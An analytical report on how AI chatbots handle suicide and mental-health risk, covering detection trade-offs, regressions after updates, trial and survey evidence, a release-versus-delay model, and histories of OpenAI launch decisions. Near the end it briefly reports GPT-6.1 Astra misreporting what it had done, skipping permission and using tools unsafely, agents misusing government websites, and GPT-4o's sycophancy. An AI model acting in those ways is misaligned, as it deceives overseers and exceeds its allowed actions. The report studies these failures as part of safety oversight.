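OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. In 100,000 messages, a classifier that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would catch 45 of the 50 real cases and wrongly flag about 1,000 other messages. Only about 4% of the flagged messages would be real cases. A classifier that needed stronger evidence to flag a message would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real cases.

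A helpline banner does little harm if someone sees it by mistake. Moving the conversation to a safer model is also a mild response, since the user can keep talking. But routing only works if the classifier detects the danger, and the Raines' lawyers allege that OpenAI's software scored their son's last image at zero risk.

A human reviewer can reassess a message that software has misread, which matters most before a drastic step such as alerting a parent. But spending five minutes on each of the 1.5 million ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week would take 125,000 hours, or more than 3,000 full-time staff. False alarms would add to that. Anthropic also has procedures for cases that its software did not find. It says that when a user or someone else reports a concern, it assesses how specific and imminent the risk of suicide is.

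Some safeguards barely worsen chats for other users. When OpenAI tested its safety summaries, the quality of everyday replies stayed about the same, and users had no meaningful preference between chats with and without the summaries.

### Repairs that later updates undo

Training a model on one behaviour can change others, so the next version may lose an earlier fix. In June 2026 Anthropic reported "some regressions" in how Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model, discussed suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with them by changing the model's instructions on claude.ai. Nepal and colleagues found that newer chatbots gave up sooner when a user declined help.

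OpenAI's data also show that a high score for one model does not guarantee that later models will do as well. Its October 2025 model scored 97% on a test of emotional reliance. But in real use, the share of replies that broke OpenAI's rules on that subject more than doubled between two later models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The 97% score came from a different test, so it cannot show how much of the repair was lost.

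This increase in rule-breaking came even though OpenAI had said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies to its standard tests for new models. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* describes new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. These should catch more regressions, but they will help only if someone is willing to hold back an update that fails them.

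### Clinicians' disagreements about a good reply

Fixing chatbots also requires a standard for good replies, and clinicians do not fully agree on one. When OpenAI's experts rated the same replies as desirable or undesirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Two people who each labeled half the replies desirable at random would agree 50% of the time, so the experts were about halfway between chance and complete agreement. The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study agreed even less. OpenAI's 92% figure is the share of replies that an automated grader judged to follow the company's rules, so it doesn't show how many clinicians would approve of them.

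Caution can also conflict with engagement. A chatbot that keeps repeating a hotline number may drive away someone who wants to talk, but one that keeps talking may replace people who could help. Common Sense Media concluded from its tests of Claude that a general assistant "can't reliably calibrate its role" between giving information, listening and referring someone elsewhere. The tests are good evidence that Claude often got the balance wrong, but they don't show that future models can't get it right. Goel's results suggest that clear instructions would help with at least part of the problem.

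Schwettmann, who worked on Transluce's study, told Axios that there will always be failures and that the solution is to anticipate them, not to create a perfect model. If she is right, fixing chatbots has to mean making their failures rare and mild enough to accept.

### Three possible thresholds

| Threshold | What it would require | A relevant result | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help with self-harm | The chatbot never gives instructions or encouragement | On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 gave no harmful reply to risky single messages about suicide and self-harm | Distress that the chatbot ignores |
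| A minimum rate of referral | For example, a crisis resource in 95% of the replies that need one | 99.7% of first replies in Nepal's test contained a referral | What the chatbot does next |
| Parity with a trained human | The chatbot fails no more often than professionals given the same cases | In a 2025 test, therapists responded inappropriately 7% of the time and models at least 20% | Faults that the chosen cases do not reveal |

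The ban on helping with self-harm is the easiest threshold to justify, since a chatbot can benefit other users without encouraging anyone to die. A company cannot prove that its chatbot will never break the ban, but it can show that the rate is below a stated limit. It would also need to avoid refusing harmless questions. With the claude.ai instructions, Fable 5.1's rate of harmless replies to risky messages rose from 99.3% to 100%, but its rate of refusing harmless questions on the same subjects also rose, from zero to 0.45%. That is a small increase, though someone researching suicide prevention might be among those refused.

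A minimum referral rate is easy to measure, but a chatbot could meet it without helping anyone by attaching a hotline number to every sad message and otherwise ignoring what the person said. A useful standard would include implied distress and check what happens after the user declines the first referral.

Doing as well as a trained human comes closest to what most people would mean by a safe chatbot, but the comparison is hard to set up. In the 2025 test, therapists responded to short written cases, which is not how they normally treat patients. Therapists can also follow up the next week. And a blind spot in a popular chatbot affects everyone who uses it, not just one therapist's patients. A chatbot could match therapists' average failure rate and still fail one kind of person every time, so it should match them for each important group, not just on average.

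A company could combine the three by setting a very low limit on replies that help users harm themselves, requiring referrals in conversations where the user hints at distress or resists help, and having outside clinicians compare the chatbot's replies with those of professionals without knowing which were which. A pass would apply only to the tested combination of model version, instructions and safeguards, so the company would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed any of them.

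## Weighing the harm of release against the cost of delay

To compare releasing a chatbot with delaying it, a company needs at least rough estimates of how many people its bad replies harm, how many other people it helps, and what all of them would do without it. The company may know how often the chatbot gives a bad reply without knowing any of these.

### How many users are in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated what percentage of ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. The table applies these estimates to a billion weekly users.

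| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per billion users |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.5 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700,000 |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.5 million |

Some people belong in more than one row. The percentages are a year old, and OpenAI warned that they might change materially as its methods and users changed. Belli and colleagues give a lower estimate for the first figure, 1.2 million people a week, because ChatGPT had fewer users in 2025.

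These figures include everyone who showed signs of distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. They include people who had been suicidal for years before using ChatGPT, and people who felt better after the conversation and called a friend. But a user whom ChatGPT persuaded to stop taking a medicine would not be included unless they also showed one of these signs.

Software that looks for warning signs also raises false alarms. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a small trial in which 8% of participants triggered a safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and found nobody who met their criteria for outreach.

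Most people who attempt suicide survive. Belli and colleagues cite 2.2 million attempts and more than 48,000 deaths in the US in 2024, and an estimated 746,000 suicides worldwide in 2021, about 9 per 100,000 people. If ChatGPT's users died by suicide at that worldwide rate, there would be about 1,800 deaths among them every week even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised or lowered the rate by 1%, the difference would be more than 900 deaths a year, far more than all the deaths in the lawsuits. A change of that size, spread across many countries, would be very hard to notice.

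### What users report

In surveys, people say directly whether a chatbot helped or hurt them. Between 27 October and 3 November 2025, Censuswide polled 2,000 British people aged 16 and over for Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*. About 740 of them (37%) had used a chatbot to support their mental health. The percentages below are shares of those 740.

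| What users reported | Share | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot was beneficial | 66% | 490 |
| It gave useful information about managing suicidal thoughts | 21% | 155 |
| It helped them avoid a potential mental-health crisis | 20% | 150 |
| It gave harmful information about suicide | 11% | 80 |
| It triggered or worsened symptoms of psychosis | 11% | 80 |
| It made them more anxious or depressed | 11% | 80 |
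| It triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts | 9% | 65 |

The survey did not measure how serious the benefits or harms were, so subtracting the 9% from the 20% cannot show whether chatbots do more good than harm. A "potential" crisis may be anything from a bad evening to a suicide attempt, and the same person may have reported both a benefit and a harm.

Self-reports also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Someone who felt desperate, talked to a chatbot and then felt better may credit the chatbot, though the feeling might have passed anyway. Someone who felt worse afterwards may blame the chatbot, though they might have got worse anyway. People who died can't answer a survey, and people in hospital are unlikely to. A person whose delusion the chatbot confirmed may sincerely say that the chatbot helped.

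Reports from professionals avoid some of these problems. In *Therapists warn of dangers as children turn to AI*, published by BACP, a British professional body for counsellors, 19% of therapists reported that children had received harmful mental-health advice from AI. That is a share of therapists rather than children, and one therapist may see dozens of children. *Experts raise the alarm over rise in use of AI* (2026), from the charity Mind, says the charity had recorded no safeguarding concerns about AI before 2026, but that they made up nearly 10% of the concerns reported to it in the first half of that year. Harm may have become more common, or staff may have learned to ask about chatbots.

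### What trials have measured

A randomised trial can show what would have happened without the chatbot, because chance decides who gets it. The best-known trial tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College had been developing since 2019. According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), the researchers enrolled 210 people with depression, an anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 people Therabot for four weeks and gave the other 104 no access. Among those who had it, symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51%, anxiety by 31% and concerns related to eating disorders by 19%. These falls are measured from the start of the trial, so they overstate Therabot's effect if the control group also improved. Therabot's users still improved significantly more than the control group.

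During the Therabot trial, trained staff checked every reply after it was sent and contacted the participant if it was inappropriate, according to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. The trial's abstract, *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, reports that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and corrected 13 replies, some of which had given medical advice. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff corrected roughly one reply in 2,000.

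Staff intervened 15 times among 106 people, or about once for every seven. If the 1.5 million ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning in a week needed help at the same rate, staff would have to intervene more than 200,000 times. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes the group that reads troubling chats as tiny and unable to keep up. The trial is therefore good evidence for a purpose-built chatbot with close supervision and weak evidence for ChatGPT. Its researchers warn that generative AI can become dangerous to people in crisis when no clinician is watching. Two of them have since founded a company to bring Therabot to market, so they have an interest in both its success and that warning.

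A smaller trial, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026), did test ChatGPT. It followed 147 English-speaking adults for three weeks. The researchers asked 44 people to use a therapy app called ChatMind and 60 to talk to ChatGPT three times a week about whatever was bothering them, and told 43 not to use any chatbot for psychological help. On a standard depression questionnaire, both chatbot groups improved more than the group without one, by 0.47 standard deviations for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. Researchers would usually call these differences small to moderate.

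There are several reasons for caution. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, on well-being or on a second measure of depression. The comparison between ChatGPT and no chatbot was exploratory, and Kuta and colleagues did not correct it for the number of comparisons they made. Participants knew which group they were in, which can affect how people describe their mood. Only 39% of the ChatMind group and 62% of the ChatGPT group completed all their sessions. The researchers excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, so the trial provides little evidence about the people whom bad advice is most likely to harm.

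The ChatGPT group mostly used GPT-4o, the model that plaintiffs in the first group of lawsuits against OpenAI blame for several deaths. The trial's results and the plaintiffs' claims could both be true, because a model can make the average user slightly less depressed and still endanger a few people. A trial with 60 users would probably not include any of them.

### Loneliness and dependence

Harm to relationships develops slowly, so researchers have run longer experiments to look for it. In one, Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to type or use one of two voices, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked.

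On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but also spent less time with other people. Neither change is much evidence of ChatGPT's effect, because the study had no comparison group that went without a chatbot. Fang and colleagues point out that the holidays or the season could explain both.

The most quoted result is that heavier users ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use was not randomly assigned. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which removes one alternative explanation but not others. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more because of it.

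The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are stronger evidence. People assigned to discuss personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Chatbots that talk about feelings may therefore reduce emotional dependence while increasing loneliness.

A separate trial did include people without a chatbot, assigning 183 participants either to chat with an AI companion or to play word games every day for 21 days. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises the trial as finding that the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. A trial of this size could miss a small effect, and its average could hide a large effect on a few people, but it does not support the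 idea that companions make most users lonelier within three weeks.

Longer use may change where people look for help. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) describes a month-long study in which people at first preferred humans for emotional support, but shifted towards AI after routine conversations in which nobody had prompted the chatbot to offer such support. If this happens widely, releasing a chatbot will make its users more likely to look for another chatbot, and less likely to talk to a friend, if they later lose access to it.

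Chatbots can influence decisions as well as moods. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people had 20-minute conversations with an AI and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. It also cites evidence that people seldom adopt moral advice when the AI justifies it badly. So people do not follow chatbots blindly, but this gives them little protection when bad advice is justified persuasively.

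### What psychiatric records show

Trials tend to leave out people with severe mental illness, but their medical records sometimes mention chatbots. Danish researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including misspellings. According to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, they found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently, discussed their disagreements and identified 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them. The most common harm was worsened delusions, in 11 patients.

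The 38 cases don't establish how often chatbots harm patients. Nobody knows how many of the 54,000 patients used one, and 38 out of 126 isn't a reliable rate among users, because clinicians are more likely to write about a chatbot that seems to have caused trouble. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*. He may be right, since the search could find only what staff had noticed and written down.

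The researchers say the study does not prove that chatbots caused the harm. A patient whose delusions are getting worse may start talking to a chatbot about them all night, and a clinician reading the chats afterwards would find it hard to tell which came first. Some other patients used chatbots in ways that may have helped, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

Østergaard nevertheless thinks there is enough evidence to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and says he is "not impressed" by the trials of AI therapy so far. His view is compatible with the trials' results, because people with mild depression may benefit from the same agreeable manner that is dangerous to someone with paranoia.

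### A model of delay

A simple model shows how these kinds of evidence bear on the decision. Suppose a company has a new chatbot with a known fault. It can release the chatbot now and fix the fault while people use it, or fix the fault first. The model counts serious harms, such as a suicide attempt or a psychotic episode that puts someone in hospital, per million would-be users.

| Symbol | Meaning |
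|---|---|
| *h* | Serious harms the chatbot causes each month before repair |
| *h′* | Serious harms it causes each month after repair |
| *b* | Serious harms it prevents each month |
| *s* | Share of users who turn to a substitute if the company delays |
| *h*ₛ, *b*ₛ | Serious harms that the substitute would cause and prevent each month if all the users turned to it |
| *R* | Months the repair takes if the chatbot is in use |
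| *D* | Months the repair takes if the chatbot is on the shelf |

*D* is at least as long as *R*, because a company can learn from use as well as from tests. After *D* months the repaired chatbot is available under either policy, so only the first *D* months matter.

If the company releases the chatbot, users spend *R* months with the faulty version and the remaining *D* − *R* months with the repaired one:

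net harm of release = *R*(*h* − *b*) + (*D* − *R*)(*h′* − *b*)

If it delays, a share *s* of the users spend all *D* months with the substitute. The model assumes that the others use nothing that affects their risk:

net harm of delay = *D* × *s* × (*h*ₛ − *b*ₛ)

The numbers in the following examples are invented. Suppose the faulty chatbot causes 5 serious harms a month and the repaired one causes 1. The substitute is a less careful chatbot that causes 6 serious harms a month and prevents 2. Repair takes 3 months if the faulty chatbot is in use and 6 months if its release is delayed.

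In the first example, the company's chatbot prevents 3 serious harms a month, and half of its users would turn to the substitute.

- Release: 3 × (5 − 3) + 3 × (1 − 3) = 6 − 6 = 0
- Delay: 6 × 0.5 × (6 − 2) = 12

The company should release the chatbot. In the second example, it prevents only 1 serious harm a month, and a quarter of its users would use the substitute.

- Release: 3 × (5 − 1) + 3 × (1 − 1) = 12 + 0 = 12
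- Delay: 6 × 0.25 × (6 − 2) = 6

Now the company should delay, even though the fault, the repair and the substitute are the same as before. With a billion users, the wrong choice would lead to 12,000 extra serious harms in the first example and 6,000 in the second.

With the other numbers fixed, the net harm of release is 18 − 6*b* and the net harm of delay is 24*s*, so release is better when *b* is greater than 3 − 4*s*.

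| | *s* = 0 | *s* = 0.25 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 1 | Delay | Delay | Equal | Release |
| *b* = 2 | Delay | Equal | Release | Release |
| *b* = 3 | Equal | Release | Release | Release |

Two people can agree about everything that tests measure and still disagree about release, because they may differ on how many people the chatbot saves or how bad its users' alternatives are.

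The net harm of release in the first example rises from 0 to 12, the same as for delay, if the repair fails, so that *h′* stays at 5, or if it takes six months in use instead of three. A company that argues for release and repair therefore needs evidence that it can make the repair and that use will speed it up.

What users turn to instead can also reverse the result. If the users in the first example turned to friends and clinicians who caused 1 serious harm a month and prevented 2, delay would have a net harm of −3 and would be better than release.

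For an update, *s* is 1 because every user keeps the current version, so the company doesn't have to guess what they would use instead. It can also observe how that version behaves, but it still has to estimate how many people each version harms and helps.

### Why nobody knows *b* and *s*

Tests before release mostly concern *h*. Belli and colleagues designed VERA-MH on the principle of "first, do no harm", so it measures whether a chatbot is safe, not whether it helps. A chatbot could therefore get the top score without preventing any suicides.

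The survey and the trials come closer to measuring benefit, but neither gives a value for *b*. If all of the 20% in the British survey really avoided a serious crisis, the chatbots prevented 200,000 crises per million people who used them for their mental health. That is so far above the invented values of 1 to 3 that the crises respondents reported can hardly be the kind of event *b* measures. The trials measured average symptoms, and nobody knows how many emergencies a small fall in average depression prevents.

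A trial would have to be enormous to measure how often emergencies occur. Kuta and colleagues had 104 people in their two chatbot groups and reported no safety incidents. Under the 3/*n* rule for trials that observe no harm, that result is compatible with serious harm to as many as 29,000 people per million over the three weeks. To lower that limit to 5 per million in a month, researchers would have to follow about 600,000 people for a month and see no serious harm.

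Companies have enough users for a study of that size. If a company introduced a feature in randomly chosen regions first, researchers could compare emergency admissions in regions with and without it. Because the company can see only the chats and hospitals can see only the visits, they would have to share data without exposing individual patients. The company would also have to believe the feature was probably safe, since otherwise the company would be knowingly putting people in danger.

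The value of *s* should be easier to find, but few people have looked for it. In Mind's survey, 60% of people who had used a chatbot for their mental health in the past year had used it instead of formal support such as a doctor or talking therapy. That 60% is made up of 31% who preferred the chatbot, 18% who could not get formal support and 11% who said the available support did not meet their needs. These answers don't show what people would do without a chatbot. Those who could not get formal support would probably still be unable to get it, but they might confide in a friend or try another chatbot.

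MindSite News reports that many people in outpatient therapy also use chatbots. If a chatbot disappeared, they might wait for their next appointment instead. The value of *s* may therefore be quite different for them than for people on a waiting list, and a national average would not describe either group well.

A company could learn more by asking users what they did during a long outage, which would be cheap compared with a trial. A company that defends release by arguing that users would otherwise turn to something worse should be willing to ask them.

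### Who is harmed and who is helped

The model adds up harms and benefits regardless of who receives them. In the first example, the released chatbot causes 18 serious harms per million users over six months and prevents 18. The net harm is zero, but the 18 people harmed are probably not the 18 who were helped.

An average can also hide a group that is harmed far more often than everyone else. An average of 5 harms per million could mean 32 per million among a tenth of users and 2 per million among the rest. If the chatbot prevented 3 per million in both groups, nine-tenths of users would be safer with it from the first day, but the other tenth would be in much greater danger. A company that could identify that tenth should keep the chatbot from them and release it to everyone else. If it could not identify them, releasing the chatbot would make a vulnerable minority bear the risk for the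 majority's benefit.

Medicine often accepts that a treatment will injure some people, but a surgeon's patient usually agrees to the risk beforehand, hoping to benefit personally. The model has no term for consent, so it counts harm to an adult who understood the danger the same as harm to a 13-year-old who did not. Most people would think the company had wronged the child more seriously.

It also counts only serious harm, leaving out smaller effects such as a month of slightly greater loneliness or help with a student's essay. Most users will only ever experience these smaller effects. Including them could change the answer, but then someone would have to decide how much help with essays would justify one psychotic episode, and many people would refuse to make that trade.

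### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

The model gives equal weight to deaths the chatbot causes and deaths it could have prevented. Many people think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. A man who pushes a stranger into a river has done something worse than a man who walks past a drowning stranger, even if both strangers die.

The model can allow for this by multiplying each harm the company causes by a weight *k*. In the first example, the company causes 18 harms by releasing the chatbot and prevents 18, so the weighted total is 18*k* − 18. If it delays, the total is still 12, because the substitute causes those harms and the company only fails to prevent them. The two totals are equal when *k* is 5/3. Someone who thinks causing a harm is twice as bad as failing to prevent one should choose delay, even though release leaves fewer people harmed.

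Supporters of delay can defend such a weight by pointing out that people have a stronger right not to be endangered by a company's product than to be supplied with a new one. The company also controls its own chatbot, but not what a rival's chatbot will tell the people who use that one instead.

Supporters of release can reply that a person who would have died without the chatbot loses as much as a person who dies because of it. They argue that the only reason to favour the second person is that the company would be to blame for the death, and that a company that lets more people die to avoid blame seems to be protecting itself. This reply is strong when the numbers are well established, as they were for road deaths in RAND's study of self-driving cars. It is weaker when the company has guessed how many people it will save, because it has a financial reason to guess high.

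The distinction between harming people and failing to help them also becomes less clear once people depend on the product. A company that never launches a chatbot fails to help its potential users, but one that invites lonely people to confide in a chatbot every night and then shuts it down without warning has helped to create the danger they face. It therefore owes them things it doesn't owe strangers, such as notice and a referral to other support.

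A government that bans a chatbot stops people from accepting help that someone else is offering, whereas a company that delays its own chatbot declines to offer help. The ban is more like holding back a rescuer than like walking past someone who is drowning. If the chatbot would have saved some of those people, the government shares responsibility for their deaths, so it needs evidence about *b* and *s* as much as the company does.

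## What companies did when they had to decide on a release

Companies have had to decide on releases without knowing how many people a chatbot would harm or save. Most of the decisions on public record are OpenAI's, partly because many of its current and former employees have talked to reporters.

### The launch of GPT-4o, May 2024

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to use its "preparedness" tests, which look for abilities that could cause a catastrophe, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The company's leaders had scheduled the launch for May 2024. According to a Washington Post investigation in the Sun Journal, testers compressed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. Three people familiar with the matter said some safety team members felt pressured to hurry. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

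A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team replied that a week had been enough to finish the tests, though he admitted the timing was "squeezed". He had expected the problem and had agreed on a fallback with the company's leaders in April. If the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners and promised more time in future.

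The fallback was a sensible precaution, but it meant that after a bad result OpenAI would have released a different version on the same date. The employees dismayed by the rush still expected the model to pass, so the episode is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than of a dangerous product. It also has little bearing on the deaths that families blame on GPT-4o, because the hurried tests covered catastrophic risks. A second week of those tests would not have shown how the model treated a suicidal teenager over months of conversation.

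OpenAI already had reason to test for that. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, policy researcher Gretchen Krueger asked the company's language model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. It sometimes replied with disturbing, detailed guidance. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported this in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Krueger told them that some of the harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

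### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI later said that by 2025 it required ChatGPT updates to go through several checks. Automated tests measured skills such as maths and coding. Safety tests, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested replies to questions about suicide and health. Experienced staff talked to the model in what the company calls a "vibe check". Finally, in an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of people using the old one.

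Engineers made many candidate versions of the April update. One that staff called HH clearly won the A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought something was wrong with it. One member said that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly.

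The accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. If the decision-makers knew about it, they overrode a much clearer warning than OpenAI's account suggests.

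The company gave more weight to the approval of users who had tried the model than to the testers' impressions, and it began the rollout on Thursday 24 April.

That approval was weaker evidence than it looked, because people often like flattery and a sycophantic model could win an A/B test as easily as a better one. The testers' unease was more likely if the model really was sycophantic. As an invented example, suppose that 10 in every 100 updates are sycophantic, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of those and 10% of the rest. They would be uneasy about 15 updates, of which 6, or 40%, would be sycophantic. If both kinds of update were equally likely to win the A/B test, winning it would not change that figure. Even a much smaller chance of sycophancy would have justified a few more weeks of testing, since users would have kept the version they had.

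A small A/B test is also a poor way to detect harm to a minority of users. OpenAI has not said how many people took part in this one, but if 100,000 did, the company's later estimates imply that about 70 of them would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The update could have made all 70 worse without noticeably changing the average rating.

Users complained almost immediately after the launch. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI soon regretted the launch and began the rollback on Monday 28 April.

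The rollback restored a version from late March that staff called GG. OpenAI said GG's responses were "more balanced" than HH's, but Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. Adam Raine died on 11 April, so if he was using the default model, he was talking to GG in his last days. GPT-5, the next default model, was less likely to validate users, but OpenAI did not release it until August.

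OpenAI also promised to start treating personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (a model's tendency to make things up) as possible reasons to block a launch. It would do this even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions, and even if the A/B test looked good.

### Bringing GPT-4o back and then retiring it

When protests led OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back in August 2025, Altman said that paying customers could keep it and that the company would decide when to retire it based on how many people used it, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

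That October, Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental-health problems than GPT-4o, the model it replaced, but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI was therefore selling access to a model that outside experts considered less safe. It could defend this as respect for adults' choices, although some of the people who most wanted GPT-4o's agreeable manner were probably also the most likely to be harmed by it.

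In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told all employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. He wrote that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the message. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The New York Times had reported hundreds of millions of users, so the true number may have been several times higher.

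Many of these users were distressed. When Altman appeared on a live podcast that month, thousands of messages about GPT-4o arrived in the chat. Users complained that the newer models were colder and that their safeguards discouraged the sort of relationship they had with GPT-4o. OpenAI pointed to new settings for warmth and friendliness. Before the model was removed, Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, predicted that some people would grieve as they would for a friend, because "they're losing their support system".

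Some users tried to build their own copies with the help of GPT-4o itself, which software developers could still access. These copies may lack ChatGPT's helpline banners and its monitoring for signs of crisis, so the retirement may have left these users with an even riskier chatbot.

OpenAI had said that it would base its decision on the number of users, and nearly everyone had already stopped using GPT-4o by the time it was retired. The retirement is therefore poor evidence that a company will withdraw a popular model because it is dangerous.

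### The adult mode that OpenAI postponed

OpenAI faced a similar question five years before Altman promised erotica for verified adults, because the companion app Replika ran on its technology. Some Replika users were distraught when the app began charging for erotic messages, and said they needed their companions to cope with depression or suicidal thoughts. Some OpenAI employees thought supplying Replika was too risky, while others thought adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies eventually stopped working together.

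This time OpenAI said it would ask a new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' well-being, but it had already announced the feature. When it briefed the council in January 2026, the members unanimously opposed the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent and that minors would gain access. One member, citing users who had died by suicide after becoming attached to ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI could create a chatbot that coached people towards suicide. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that OpenAI kept working on the feature anyway.

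OpenAI first planned to launch adult mode in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the feature again, saying it wanted to focus on other products, Sherwood News reported. Later that month it shelved adult mode indefinitely, this time saying it wanted long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a decision.

By then OpenAI had several other reasons to stop. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and when engineers retrained them on it, the models also produced scenes of illegal acts that were hard to filter out. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the age checks mistook about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million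 users under 18 each week, so at that rate 12 million of them could have reached the feature. Some investors also asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which of these reasons was decisive. The advisers' opposition was not enough by itself, since work continued for about two months after they objected. The Next Web suspects that the investors were the deciding factor. OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to stop, so adult mode is a weak test of whether it would give up a profitable feature to protect vulnerable users.

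### GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelled in September 2026

GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test, because OpenAI had more to lose. The company had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, in October 2026. According to a Wall Street Journal report, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But OpenAI's researchers found that it did worse than GPT-6 Astra, released that same month, at being honest about what it had and had not done and at asking permission before continuing with tasks. It also sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

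On 28 September news broke that OpenAI had cancelled the release. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). As in April 2025, the objections came from OpenAI's own staff, but this time they had test results showing a decline from the previous model. Poor results on deception tests, which the company had mostly used to track progress in 2025, helped to stop the launch, as OpenAI had promised they could.

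Other events also gave OpenAI reason to be careful about these faults. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that in August the company had slowed the development and release of new models over concerns about security and alignment (how closely a model does what people want). OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer, had used American and Australian government websites in ways it had not intended. The reports do not connect those incidents to GPT-6.1 Astra.

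Users lost little from the cancellation, because they still had GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may not have lost much either. Its safety report on the next model, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), came out on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. The report has a section on deception.

Neither fault had much to do with people in distress. The reports do not mention how GPT-6.1 Astra responded to someone who was suicidal or delusional, so they do not show whether poor responses to such users would also have stopped the launch.

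### Which faults have stopped a launch

The table sets these decisions beside one of Anthropic's.

| Release | Warning before the decision | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Employees complained of rushed tests | Launched on the planned date |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Testers felt that the model was off | Launched, then rolled back |
| ChatGPT's adult mode, 2025–26 | Advisers objected, age checks failed and models produced illegal scenes | Postponed twice, then shelved |
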